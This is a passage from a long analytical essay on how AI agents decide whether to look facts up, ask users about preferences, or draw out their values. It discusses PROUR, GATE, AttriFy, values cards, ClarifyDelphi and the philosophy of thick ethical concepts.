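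| Calculation verification | World | 1,751 | 9.2% | The agent computes $255 where the tools show $305 |
| Plan completion verification | World | 1,243 | 6.5% | The agent rebooks without checking that the old booking is cancelled |
| Unnecessary questions | World | 645 | 3.4% | The agent asks for an order detail that its tools can retrieve |
| Rule or policy retrieval | World | 596 | 3.1% | The agent is unsure whether it may remove a passenger |
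| Partial completion | World | 38 | 0.2% | The agent declares success with part of the request undone |

The world-side cases make up 89.1% of the uncertain steps, and the one user-side case makes up the other 10.9%. Some of these steps involve no question, as when an agent adds up a fare wrongly, so the table does not show that a tenth of agents' questions are about preferences.

In the largest case, Li and colleagues describe the missing user ID and reservation ID as something the agent can resolve by looking up a profile. But none of the airline tools that Yao and colleagues list can find a customer from a name or an email address. The agent can retrieve the details of a customer or a reservation, but the customer has to supply an ID to start from. The shop's tools can find a customer by email address, or by name and postcode, but the customer supplies those details too. If many of the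 6,438 steps are like this, users hold well over 10.9% of the missing information, and the additional share would be facts, not preferences.

### An email address and a reason for a return

To set PROUR's limits and test its choices, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label another 480 steps using a written rubric, and again corrected the labels themselves. Under the rubric, a step is "epistemic" if the agent should next establish a concrete fact, "aleatoric" if the user has to express a preference or choose between options, and free of uncertainty if the agent can proceed.

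Under the rubric, asking "What is your email address?" is epistemic because the agent wants a concrete fact. This puts the request on the world side, although the agent is asking the user. The placement is odder still because the shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else, even if the customer has already given a user ID. The shop has the address on file, but the agent needs to hear it from the customer because looking it up wouldn't confirm who they are.

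An epistemic label fits the subject of the question but misidentifies who has to answer it. It sends the step to VERIFY, where the module has no way to ask the customer. This probably does little practical harm, since the agent can still ask for the address as an ordinary reply in ACT mode.

The rubric makes the opposite error with return reasons. It labels a choice between two return reasons aleatoric, as it does choices of colour and shipping speed. But people normally return a jumper because it arrived torn or did not fit. The customer knows the reason but did not choose it the way they might choose a colour. The rubric is therefore right that the customer must answer, but wrong to class the answer as a preference rather than a fact about what happened.

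The rubric's treatment has some merit in the shop. The shop's policy requires no reason for a return, but to cancel an order the customer must confirm either "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". The refund is the same for either reason, so the agent only needs an answer to fill in the form. At the airline, however, the reason can determine whether a cancellation is allowed. More than a day after booking, the agent can cancel an economy ticket only if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the customer has insurance and a reason that it covers, such as illness or bad weather. An agent that treated the reason as a preference would invite customers to pick whichever reason qualifies.

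The table of 19,022 steps has the same problem. Its example of a user-side step includes selecting a cancellation reason, so some of the 2,075 steps are about facts, and the table does not show how many.

### How well the routing works

The main measure of PROUR's choices is macro-F1. For each mode, precision is the share of PROUR's choices of that mode that were correct, and recall is the share of steps needing that mode that PROUR recognised. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the modes' F1 scores, so a rare mode counts as much as a common one. A router that labelled all 19,022 steps world-side would be right 89.1% of the time, but its F1 would be 94% for the world side and zero for the user side, giving a macro-F1 of only 47%.

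On 240 airline steps that Li and colleagues had not used to set the limits, PROUR had a macro-F1 of 74%. The same language model, Qwen3-8B, scored 54% when they simply prompted it to pick a mode. This is good evidence that comparing several readings of the goal works better than asking the model for a mode directly. However, the correct answers come from the rubric, so a router is marked correct for sending the request for an email address to VERIFY.

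PROUR had the most trouble recognising when to ask the user. On the shop steps used to set the limits, its F1 was 0.76 for VERIFY, 0.70 for ACT and 0.68 for CLARIFY. User-side steps made up 60 of the 150 uncertain steps in that set (40%), compared with 10.9% in the big table. Where such steps are rarer, the same rate of false alarms would make a larger share of PROUR's questions to the user unnecessary. When GLM-4-32B replaced Qwen3-8B, VERIFY had the lowest F1 instead, and the best limits were 0.20 and 0.08.

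Better routing also helped agents finish their tasks. Without help, a Qwen3-8B agent completed an average of 17.4% of tasks across the shop and the airline. PROUR raised this to 28.2% and cut the average number of steps from 28.9 to 21.3. The best of five earlier methods reached 23.6%, and the clarifier from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, which asks only the user, reached 22.9%. The scores are low partly because the agent is a small model. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised the completion rate from 37.1% to 48.2%.

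PROUR's lead over earlier methods is less certain than its gain over an unaided agent. Zhou and colleagues note that later audits found faults in the tasks and scoring of this version of τ-bench. On a newer version with corrected tasks, PROUR's lead over the best earlier method shrank from 4.6 points to 1.8. A language model played the customer throughout, so the results don't show whether real customers would find the questions less burdensome.

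The 20-point gap in macro-F1 for routing also had little effect on the airline tasks. PROUR completed 29.3% of them, and the version that picked a mode by prompt completed 28.0%. With three runs of each of the 50 tasks, that is a difference of two runs in 150.

Li and colleagues also switched off one mode at a time. An agent that could use CLARIFY but not VERIFY completed 25.2% of tasks, and one that could use VERIFY but not CLARIFY completed 22.9%. Clarification helped more on average, although only 10.9% of the uncertain steps were user-side. One likely reason is that the agent can look things up with its own tools, without VERIFY. The results also varied by setting: VERIFY alone did slightly better than the full system on the airline tasks and slightly worse than no help on the shop tasks. Still, the average result fits the point from decision theory that how often a kind of uncertainty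 occurs is a poor guide to how much resolving it is worth.

### Preferences and values on file

The email address and the return reason show that who holds the answer to a question and what that answer is about can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | The user has to supply the answer | The agent can look the answer up |
|---|---|---|
| **About facts** | Can the father climb stairs? Did the customer order by mistake? | Is there a vacancy? What is the fare? |
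| **About what someone wants or values** | Ground floor or upper floor? Does company or independence matter more? | Which seat does the customer's saved profile specify? What does the father's advance directive ask for? |

Asking the user about values and looking up facts works well for the top right and bottom left cells. The top left cell contains facts held by the user, which cause problems for the rubric, and the bottom right cell contains preferences and values that somebody has written down.

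Agents increasingly use saved preferences. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) presents a web agent that builds a profile of its user and is not allowed to ask about anything the profile already contains. Once the user has told it which seat she likes, the agent can find the answer in the profile, but the answer is still about a preference. Similarly, OpenAI's Codex instructions give "which UI component should we use?" as a question Codex should not ask if exploring the code can make the answer clear. The question is worded as a request for a preference, but the existing code may show what the team has already chosen.

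A person's values can also be written down. An advance directive records which medical treatment a person would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. If the father has written that he would rather have a shorter life at home than a longer one in hospital, an agent with access to the document can learn something about his values without asking anyone, so a count of its value questions would be zero. The directive may be years out of date, but it may also be better evidence than his daughter's guess.

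The father's case also shows that the answer may lie with neither the user nor the world. He isn't using the assistant, and if he has written nothing down, no tool can retrieve his view. Sometimes nobody has the answer yet, and *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help users construct their preferences as well as elicit them.

Other ways of dividing uncertainty also leave open what the answer is about. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate "request uncertainty" from 0, for a fully specified goal, to 1, for a request missing critical details, which could be of any kind.

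A test of whether the user or the world holds the answer helps spare users needless questions, but it can't show that an agent is learning about their values. An agent could send every question to the right source and still ask users only for facts such as dates, symptoms and order numbers.

PROUR's training can reward questions about facts as well as questions about preferences. A small model writes the questions, and Li and colleagues reward a question to the user by how much the reply raises the probability that this model assigns to the user's true goal. That goal is a version of the user's hidden instructions, rewritten to remove descriptions of personality such as "shy". In their example, a customer called Alex wants to change the delivery address on an order, and the goal includes the street and the postcode, so a question that draws out the postcode can earn a reward.

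The scoring of τ-bench has the same limit. Yao and colleagues invented a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money. According to her instructions, she is also in debt and sad. The agent passes if it returns the bottle with the refund to the right card, makes no other change to the database, and tells her the two amounts she could save. It does not have to find out that she is in debt or why saving money matters to her.

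## Task parameters, preferences and values

The card for Mei Davis's refund is a task parameter, the choice of exchange is a preference, and whatever she hopes to gain by paying off her debt, such as not having to rely on her family, may be a value. In ordinary speech, all her wishes are called preferences, including any wish to be free of the debt. She can settle all three, so they can't be told apart by who has the answer.

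### Means and ends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, a ranking of one thing above another. That makes it a matter of value rather than fact, but it need not involve anything the person cares deeply about. In the entry's example, someone chooses between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Her preference depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture, and an observer who sees her take the wood can't tell which of these she wants to do.

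Her preference for the wood is instrumental if she wants it for what she believes it will bring about, and intrinsic if she wants it for its own sake. Many preferences are both, as when someone walks to work to save the fare and also enjoys the walk. An intrinsic preference isn't necessarily a value, since a man may like tea better than coffee for no further reason and not think the matter important.

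Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with hard choices, similarly distinguish ends objectives (or fundamental objectives), which matter in themselves for the decision at hand, from means objectives, which matter because they help to achieve something else. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Ralph Keeney complains that people usually list their options before considering what they want from them. He writes that people who draw up air pollution standards have usually concentrated on parts per million of various pollutants, and that they would have discovered concerns about health, visibility and jobs if they had asked those affected about their values.

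One way to get from means to ends is to keep asking "Why is that important?" The blog post *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists this among four questions from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly. Asking "How can this objective be achieved?" leads from ends back to means.

Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Asset Management* traces such a chain for a pipeline. Avoiding accidents matters because accidents can kill people, damage the environment and stop the pipeline. Keeping the pipeline running matters because it lowers repair costs and raises revenue. The article warns that scoring means and ends together counts the same thing twice. An assistant would make this mistake if it gave a care home one point for a ground-floor room and another for easy access to the garden, when the person wanted the ground floor only for the garden. A tally of what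 a model has learned about somebody's values can double-count in the same way.

Revenue is one of the ends in the pipeline example, but only relative to that decision, since few people value revenue for its own sake. In the words of a summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, "one frame's ends objective is another frame's means objective". A model that asks "why?" until the answers no longer bear on the task may therefore stop long before it reaches something the person values for its own sake.

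### Three tests

Three tests help to classify an answer as a task parameter, a preference or a value. In the belief test, a value should remain if the person's beliefs about the facts change. In the transfer test, it should predict the person's choices in unrelated tasks. In the why test, the person should have little or no further reason to give when asked "Why is that important?"

Here are some answers that might come up in the search for a care home.

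| Answer | Survives new facts? | Predicts unrelated choices? | Does "why?" lead further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on 1 June, when his lease ends | No | No | Yes |
| £4,000 a month, which is all he has | No | Yes | Yes |
| £4,000 a month, to leave money for her son's fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ground floor, because of his knees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breakfast at seven, as always | Yes | No | No |
| Company before independence | Yes | Yes | No |

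The tests agree on the first and last rows. If the daughter found out that the lease ran until July, she would change the moving date. The date is almost no help in predicting her father's other choices, and if asked why she chose it, she would point to the lease. If her father puts company first, he may lose interest in a home when he learns that its residents rarely talk to each other, but he will still want company. The same priority might also lead him to choose a group holiday over staying in a cottage alone.

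The two tests give different results for the budget. Both families would change their limit if the facts changed, so the limit is a means in both cases. But it also predicts other choices. A family with little money will look for cheap hotels and cheap cars, whatever its members value. Similarly, a man with bad knees will want a hotel with a lift and a seat near the door. The transfer test therefore cannot distinguish a lasting fact about a person from a value.

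The two budgets also get identical marks, although only one reflects a choice between the father and the son. The families differ in the content of the reply to "why?", which a yes or no in the last column doesn't show.

The father's habit of eating breakfast at seven causes the opposite problem, because it would pass two of the three tests for a value. He may want breakfast then whatever anyone tells him about the kitchen, and if the model asks why, he may say only that he has always had it then. The habit fails the transfer test because it predicts little except when he wants breakfast. That is probably the right result for most habits. But if he eats at seven because his late wife did, the habit may matter to him more than anything else on the list, and he may not mention her the first time he is asked.

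The transfer test can also reject real values. A man may care deeply about making his own medical decisions but be happy to let anyone else choose the restaurant.

Each of the other tests has a practical weakness. A model can run the belief test with a single question, such as "If the home had a lift, would you still want the ground floor?", but a yes shows only that the wish does not depend on lifts. The why test can go too far, since nearly every chain of reasons reaches "because I want him to be happy", which doesn't help anyone choose between two homes. It can also stop too soon. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) cites research finding that people facing a significant decision often fail to name up to half of the objectives they later accept as important. If the daughter can't say why the garden matters, she may not have thought of the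 reason yet.

"Why?" gives a model the most useful information of the three questions, because the reply names a reason that the model can check. If the daughter says her father loves gardening, the model can ask whether an upstairs room with a planted balcony would do.

### Email addresses, articles and stolen bread

Systems that elicit preferences have often worked without these distinctions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known early example, generative active task elicitation (GATE). In GATE, a language model interviews the user in ordinary language, then uses the transcript to predict the user's judgements about new cases.

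In experiments with 388 participants, GPT-4 tried to find out which articles people would want to read, when they thought it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses they thought a program should accept. Li and colleagues chose these topics because none has a single correct answer that a model could have learned in training. Participants spent five minutes giving information in one of several ways. In the GATE versions, GPT-4 asked them to judge examples it had made up, answer yes-or-no questions, or answer open-ended ones. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead.

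The researchers scored predictions the same way for all three subjects. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant answered "yes" and 0.2 when the participant answered "no". They then measured how much this score exceeded the one GPT-4 got by guessing without any information from the participant. A correct prediction about a plus sign in an email address therefore counted as much as one about stealing to feed a child.

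The three tests give different results for different subjects. One participant wanted to limit the part of an email address before the @ sign to 128 characters. That is a task parameter, and the participant would presumably raise the limit after learning that real customers had longer addresses. Another thought it acceptable to steal bread to feed a family but not to get back at the corporation that made it. New facts about the bakery seem unlikely to change that view, and it may well apply to other thefts. A taste in articles could resemble either case. Li and colleagues point out that someone who enjoys reading about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want a better serve.

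GATE improved predictions in all three subjects, although for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only for the version with made-up examples. On a measure that also rewarded speed, GATE beat the users' own paragraphs in 7 of 10 settings. One participant had written that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". The participant had probably forgotten about universities rather than changed their values.

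The participants also disagreed enough to make the interviews worthwhile. The average spread of their answers to a test question was 0.77 bits, where 1 bit would be an even split. This figure measures how varied the answers were, not how much they reveal about values, since people can also split evenly on a question about plus signs.

One result suggests that values differ in kind from preferences and task parameters. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play invented people, and it imitated human answers well on questions about articles and email addresses but not on moral questions. That might reflect the limits of a 2023 model as much as the nature of moral judgement.

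Grouping the three subjects together was reasonable for a study of how to ask questions, and the paper reports the results for each subject separately. But its abstract recommends the method for "complex human preferences and values", and good predictions about email addresses are no evidence that the method works for values.

In their experiment on everyday decisions, Zheng and colleagues cleanly separated task parameters from preferences by fixing the parameters in advance. The model took requirements such as a budget per person for a group dinner as given and asked only about preferences, each time offering two options with a benefit and a drawback for each. The experiment did not separate preferences from values. A participant who chose to install a smart lock without help might have wanted to save money, enjoyed that sort of job, or disliked having strangers in the house.

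### What someone means by a word

Some questions that look like requests for a preference are about the meaning of the user's words. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, distinguish attributes from preferences. An attribute is a property that has some value for every item, such as the duration of a flight. A preference is a condition the user places on attributes, such as wanting a shorter flight. They study "soft" attributes, such as the originality of an essay, which people can reasonably interpret in several ways.

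"Homely" is a soft attribute of care homes. If the daughter asks for a homely place, the model may ask whether she means a small one or one where residents bring their own furniture. Her answer shows what she means by homely, but not how much nursing care she would give up to get it.

AttriFy, a system built by Holter and colleagues, estimates the softness of a description by having a language model write ten interpretations of it and measuring how much they differ. If they differ a lot, AttriFy asks for clarification. Otherwise it writes small programs that score each text for the attribute. A study with 62 participants gave the measure some support, since the descriptions that people rated as softer also tended to receive more distinct interpretations, with a correlation of 0.73.

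The system as a whole did less well. Another 32 people used both AttriFy and an ordinary chat interface that could write the same kind of program, and rated how well they could express what they meant with each. The ratings did not differ significantly. Sixteen people preferred the chat, 12 preferred AttriFy, and 4 had no preference. Further answers also did not reliably make a description less soft. From one answer to the next on the same topic, the softness score rose 46% of the time and fell 48% of the time. One participant began with "strong reasoning" and went on to specify empirical evidence, peer-reviewed sources and the integration of findings, and the score rose from 39 to 62. The participant had become clearer about what good reasoning was, but had also given the programs more to measure.

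Holter and colleagues put eliciting preferences outside the scope of their work, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe clarification as "surfacing latent preferences that shape the meaning of a soft attribute". Both descriptions have some merit. What a teacher means by a well-argued essay depends partly on what she thinks essays are for, so a question about the meaning of a word can be value-relevant. Holter and colleagues also acknowledge that a user's description may already convey the direction of the preference.

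The finished programs may reflect little of this, however. Most (63%) relied on fixed lists of words, and 38% gave a score of zero to more than half of the essays in a sample of 200. Participants had nevertheless accepted about nine in ten of the attributes the two systems proposed.

### Interviewing people about values

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an interview method that is meant to get past slogans, rules and preferences. The method starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are "not merely instrumental".

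In the paper's example, someone is choosing a restaurant where they can reconnect with a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open, and it should allow the kind of intimacy the person values in a friendship. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it is something the person wants to uphold or cherish. Klingefjord and colleagues then narrow the definition to what people pay attention to when they choose, provided they see paying attention to it as part of living well. Under that definition, breakfast at seven would not be a value for most people, and neither would revenue.

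They focus on attention because one word can cover several values. For example, they give three descriptions of "honesty": admitting the limits of the evidence, making sure the listener doesn't misunderstand, and speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

Participants first picked one of three requests to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and one from somebody asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used. GPT-4 then asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule was meant to enable. If a participant got stuck, it might ask about a time they had lived by the value, or about somebody they admired for it. GPT-4 was instructed to check that the participant's criteria were more than a means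 to something else. It then wrote them up as a "values card", which the participant could edit.

Participants compared the cards by reading short stories, written by GPT-4, in which somebody moves from one value to another, and saying whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues collected the majority verdicts in a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links between them.

The trial involved 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, and the median participant took 15 minutes. It produced a values card for 97% of participants, including some who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", and 89.1% of all participants felt the process represented them well. People whose first messages were more ideological were no less likely to agree that their values expressed what they cared about.

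This is good evidence that people will recognise themselves in such a card, but weaker evidence that the card is accurate. A language model wrote the card and the participant approved it, and people approve things easily. The participants in AttriFy's trial accepted programs that scored most essays at zero, and Zheng and colleagues found that answering questions made people more willing to accept a faulty reply. A better check would be to test whether the card predicts what its owner does next.

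One result bears on whether values apply beyond the case in which people express them. Participants saw other people's cards and selected those they thought wise to apply to their own scenario. They selected 38.2% of the cards written for that scenario and 38.3% of those written for the others. This suggests that the cards were not tied to a single topic. But the result measures endorsement, not choices, and the software had picked cards that resembled the participant's own, which would tend to bring the two figures closer together.

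In the care-home search, the model might begin such an interview with the ground floor and ask the daughter what she looks for when she pictures her father in a room. If she says that he should be able to go outside without asking anyone, her answer can guide much more of the search than the choice of floor. Spending fifteen minutes on the interview is reasonable when choosing a care home, but not when booking a restaurant.

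### Asking for authority

Permission questions and many preference questions both take a yes or no answer, so they are easy to confuse. A model that already knew everything the daughter wanted would have no reason to ask which floor she preferred, but it should still ask before paying a deposit in her name. Wanting a room at Home K doesn't authorise anyone to sign for it. She may also authorise something she doesn't want for its own sake, such as a viewing at a home she dislikes, so that she can tell her brother she has seen it.

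In the usual calculation of a question's value, the same actions are available before and after the answer. But permission changes which actions the model may take, so an answer that grants it can be worth a lot even if the model learns nothing new about the daughter.

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, distinguish eliciting a preference from confirming that it still holds before acting on it. "Do you still want the ground floor?" is a preference question that confirms an earlier answer. "Shall I reserve the ground-floor room?" is a request for authority, though a yes also confirms the preference.

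Dey and colleagues had people choose between replies in 500 dialogues. When the evidence about the user's preference was unclear, people chose a reply that confirmed it with the user 28% of the time. When the user had stated the preference and nothing contradicted it, they did so only 2% of the time and nearly always wanted the assistant to act on it. This is a good reason to skip needless questions about preferences, but not questions about permission, because an assistant can be certain of what a user wants without having the authority to do it.

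Answers to permission questions reveal values only indirectly. If the daughter won't let the model phone a care home, she may think it too early, want to make the call herself or doubt that the model will be tactful, and a bare "no" doesn't show which. Several answers together can be more informative. If she lets the model contact any care home but never her father's doctor, she may be protecting his privacy, and the model could ask her about that. If she gives standing permission for all phone calls, the model will stop asking about them without learning anything more about her.

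### Does every detail reflect a value?

A natural objection to this sorting is that people set dates, budgets and formats for reasons, and asking "why?" often enough leads to things they care about. The daughter wants her father to move on a Saturday because she works during the week, and she won't take a day off because she hates letting her colleagues down. On this view, even a question about the date is a question about values.

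The person's values do influence the date they choose, but the model receives only the answer "Saturday", which many people with quite different priorities would also give. The question should be classified by how far the answer shifts the model's estimate of the person's values, which information gain measures.

Suppose the father will read the shortlist himself, and the model asks whether he would like it as a table or a list. To illustrate the scale with invented figures, suppose also that 52% of men who put independence first would choose a table, compared with 48% of men who put company first, and that the two priorities are equally common. If he chooses a table, the probability that he puts independence first rises from 50% to 52%. The question yields about 0.001 bits of information about his priorities. Asking whether he still goes to his card club yielded 0.28 bits, more than 240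 times as much.

Some parameters reveal more. Asking for the daughter's budget yielded 0.31 bits about her priorities when the model had no information about the family's savings. If the model already has information that the savings are tight, the same question yields nothing, because she would name £4,000 whatever her priorities were. The amount depends on the question and on the information the model already has, so it would be wrong to assign zero to every task parameter.

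A stronger version of the objection starts from research on "thin slicing", which Li and colleagues mention. This research has found that small amounts of information about a person can sometimes predict a wider range of characteristics. A model with data on millions of people might find that formats and moving dates reveal more than anyone would guess. This is possible, and researchers can test it. GATE tested each interview on new cases from the same subject, but a researcher could instead interview people about email addresses and have the model predict when they would think it right to steal bread. If the interview improved the predictions, the model would have learned about people's values from questions that nobody would call value questions; otherwise, it would have learned nothing it could use about those moral views from the answers.

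## Where facts and values run together

Some questions seem to concern facts and values at once. Whether the father has agreed to the move is a fact, but it may decide whether moving him is right. Calling a carer's treatment of him "undignified" both describes and criticises it. If the daughter has never wondered how he would rank company against independence, she may form a view only while she is answering. And what he cares about is a fact about him, just as his age is. Someone could use any of these examples to argue that value questions and factual ones are inseparable.

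### Facts that decide a moral judgement

Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) built *ClarifyDelphi*, an early system that generates questions whose answers could decide a moral judgment. It works alongside Delphi, a language model that labels a short description of an action bad, OK or good. Delphi receives no further context, so it can label offering someone a cup of coffee as acceptable even though the person might be a toddler. ClarifyDelphi generates questions to get that missing context.

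In training, the system writes a question about a situation, such as "Who did you offer it to?" A second model imagines two answers, one that should strengthen the original judgement (a colleague) and one that should weaken it (a toddler). A third model merges each answer with the situation into a single description, and Delphi gives each description a probability of being bad, OK or good. The reward measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities, p and q, are. It uses a standard quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

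reward = H((p + q) / 2) − ½ [H(p) + H(q)]

This is the same calculation as PROUR's user-side uncertainty with two readings, except that the probabilities are for moral verdicts instead of next actions. Suppose Delphi rates the toddler version 90% likely to be bad and 10% likely to be OK, and the colleague version 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be OK. "Who did you offer it to?" then scores 0.9 bits. The answer to "When did you offer it?" might lower the chance of "good" only from 90% to 80%, with the rest on "OK", so that question would score about 0.01 bits.

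If the two answers are equally likely, the reward equals the information gain about Delphi's verdict. The formula has no term for what the user cares about.

As a starting point for the system, Pyatkin and colleagues had online workers write questions about 6,425 situations, with five workers for each. They report a total of 33,000 questions, although five times 6,425 is 32,125. The workers imagined a friend or colleague asking for advice and wrote a question whose answer might change their judgement. The instructions discouraged openly moral questions. For the situation "sleeping with someone's partner", they gave "Is that a moral thing to do?" as an example of a bad question and recommended asking whether the person was in an open relationship. The dataset therefore can't show how often people would ask about values without these instructions.

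The trained system's questions are similar. In the paper's sample of 15, nine ask about circumstances, such as "What did you do?" and "What are the risks?", and four begin with "why". One asks how the user feels about somebody and one asks what a friend's wish is, but none asks what anyone considers important.

Workers then read the system's questions about 500 new situations and said whether they could think of one answer to each question that would support their own judgement of the situation and another that would reverse it. ClarifyDelphi scored 0.44, where 1 would mean that they could always think of both. A system that always asked a "why" question scored 0.37, and the question writer without the special reward scored 0.34. Another method wrote several questions and picked the one with the largest divergence. Answers to its questions reversed Delphi's verdict more often than answers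 to ClarifyDelphi's did (33% against 25%), but it scored only 0.35 with the workers, so a question that can change Delphi's verdict does not always seem able to change a person's.

Here is the argument for calling such questions value questions.

1. The answer to "Who did you offer it to?" can reverse a moral judgement.
2. A question whose answer can reverse a moral judgement is about values.
3. So "Who did you offer it to?" is about values.

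The second premise is false. A moral judgement needs a standard as well as a fact. Delphi supplies the standard, that toddlers shouldn't have coffee, and the user supplies only the fact. A user who thinks coffee is fine for toddlers would give the same answer as one who is appalled by it.

A defender of the argument can correctly reply that nobody picks out the relevant facts neutrally. Only someone who thinks a partner's consent matters would ask whether the relationship was open. But the question reflects the moral standards of whoever chose it. In ClarifyDelphi's case, those standards came from crowdworkers, most of them in the United States, as Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge. An observer could learn something about those workers' morals from the questions, but the user's answer that the coffee went to a colleague gives the system no information about the user's morals.

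Some of its questions do reveal more about the user. "What are you doing with your money?" asks about a choice the user has made, and the answer may well be relevant to their values. "Why did you lie to your friend?" may draw out a motive, such as protecting the friend's life. These answers are informative because they report what the person chose or was trying to do, but the answer to a question can settle a moral judgment even when the question asks about neither.

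### "Cruel" and "undignified"

Philosophers call words such as "good", "bad" and "right" thin, because they evaluate something while describing very little about it. Words such as "cruel", "generous" and "rude" are thick, because they also describe. An act can be bad in many ways, but it can be selfish only if the person gives some priority to herself over others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the label "thick" comes from a 1985 book by the philosopher Bernard Williams.

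Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, uses the word "cruel" to argue against an absolute division between facts and values. Someone who calls a child's teacher very cruel criticizes him both as a teacher and as a man. But a historian can also use the word descriptively, to report that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions.

One way to keep facts and values separate is to split a word like "undignified" into a neutral description and an attitude. The philosopher John McDowell argued that this fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument in premises, which are given here for "undignified".

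1. If "undignified" were a neutral description plus a negative attitude, an outsider could learn which things people call undignified from the description alone, without understanding what they have against them.
2. An outsider couldn't do this, at least not well enough to apply the word to new cases.
3. So "undignified" is not a neutral description plus a negative attitude.

Putnam supports the second premise by showing how hard it is to find the neutral description. "Causing deep suffering" doesn't mean the same as "cruel". Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics but were not normally cruel, while someone who corrupts a gifted young person to keep them from fulfilling their talent may be very cruel without causing obvious pain. "Undignified" is hard to define for the same reason. "Being seen undressed" wrongly includes the changing room at a swimming pool and leaves out a carer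 who talks to the father as if he were four.

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, reject the first premise instead. They think a word can have separate descriptive and evaluative parts even when the descriptive part is incomplete. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they analyse "distributively just" as meaning that something is good because of certain features it has as a distribution, without specifying which features. An outsider could then work out that the word applies only to distributions, but he would have to learn which features the speakers think make a distribution good to know which ones it applies to. Similarly, "undignified" might mean "bad because of something about how a person is treated or seen", without specifying what.

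The dispute continues, partly over whether the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning or only of how people normally use it. But both sides can agree that the outsider needs to understand an evaluation. So a model can't replace "undignified" with a checklist of facts about the home, though it can remove some of the facts from the question.

Suppose the model asks the daughter, "Would he find it undignified to have a carer help him wash?" If she says no, she may mean that he wouldn't mind, or that the home helps only residents who ask for it. The model can separate these by first asking whether a carer would help him wash, and then, "If so, would he find it undignified?" The second question is mostly about his values, though "undignified" is still a thick term. Asking "Would he dislike it?" instead would leave out dignity, since he might dislike being washed only because the bathroom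 is cold.

So only one part of the question is plainly factual. The other still combines a description of a kind of treatment with his objection to it.

The words "would he find" also matter. A model that asks "Is it undignified?" is asking for the daughter's judgement, while one that asks "Would he find it undignified?" is asking her to report his. The first form usually still conveys the evaluation, even though it is a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who reject the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" and would be reluctant even to ask, "Is Isolde chaste?" Similarly, a model that asks whether help with washing is undignified suggests there is something shameful about it. "How would he feel about a carer helping him wash?" is less leading, though the answer may be vaguer.

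Even if the father clearly agrees that help with washing is undignified, his answer doesn't show how much the indignity matters to him. Putnam discusses a classroom story from the philosopher R. M. Hare. A boy hits a classmate who has spat in his face. The teacher calls this rude, and the boy grins and admits to his victim that it was rude. For Hare, this shows that someone can accept a thick word without condemning the act. Putnam replies that the boy may well think rudeness is wrong and also think that his classmate deserved it. The father may likewise find the help undignified and accept it anyway because he is afraid of falling. The model has to ask him how he weighs the indignity against the risk of a fall.

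### Preferences that form during the answer

Some research in psychology suggests that people often have no view on a trade-off before they are asked about it, although the question assumes they do. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments that asked people to rank options in different ways. If people already had a ranking, equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same one, but they often produce different ones. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering.

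He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of these experiments on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

Gamblers first chose between a safer bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often. But they put a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

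These gamblers could lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a woman prefers the safer bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. An experimenter could sell her the long shot for 12 chips, trade her the safer bet for it, and then buy the safer bet back for 8. She would end up with neither bet and 4 fewer chips.

Slovic's explanation is that different questions draw attention to different features. Someone naming a price tends to start from the amount they could win and adjust it down, usually by too little, while someone choosing pays more attention to the chance of winning. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

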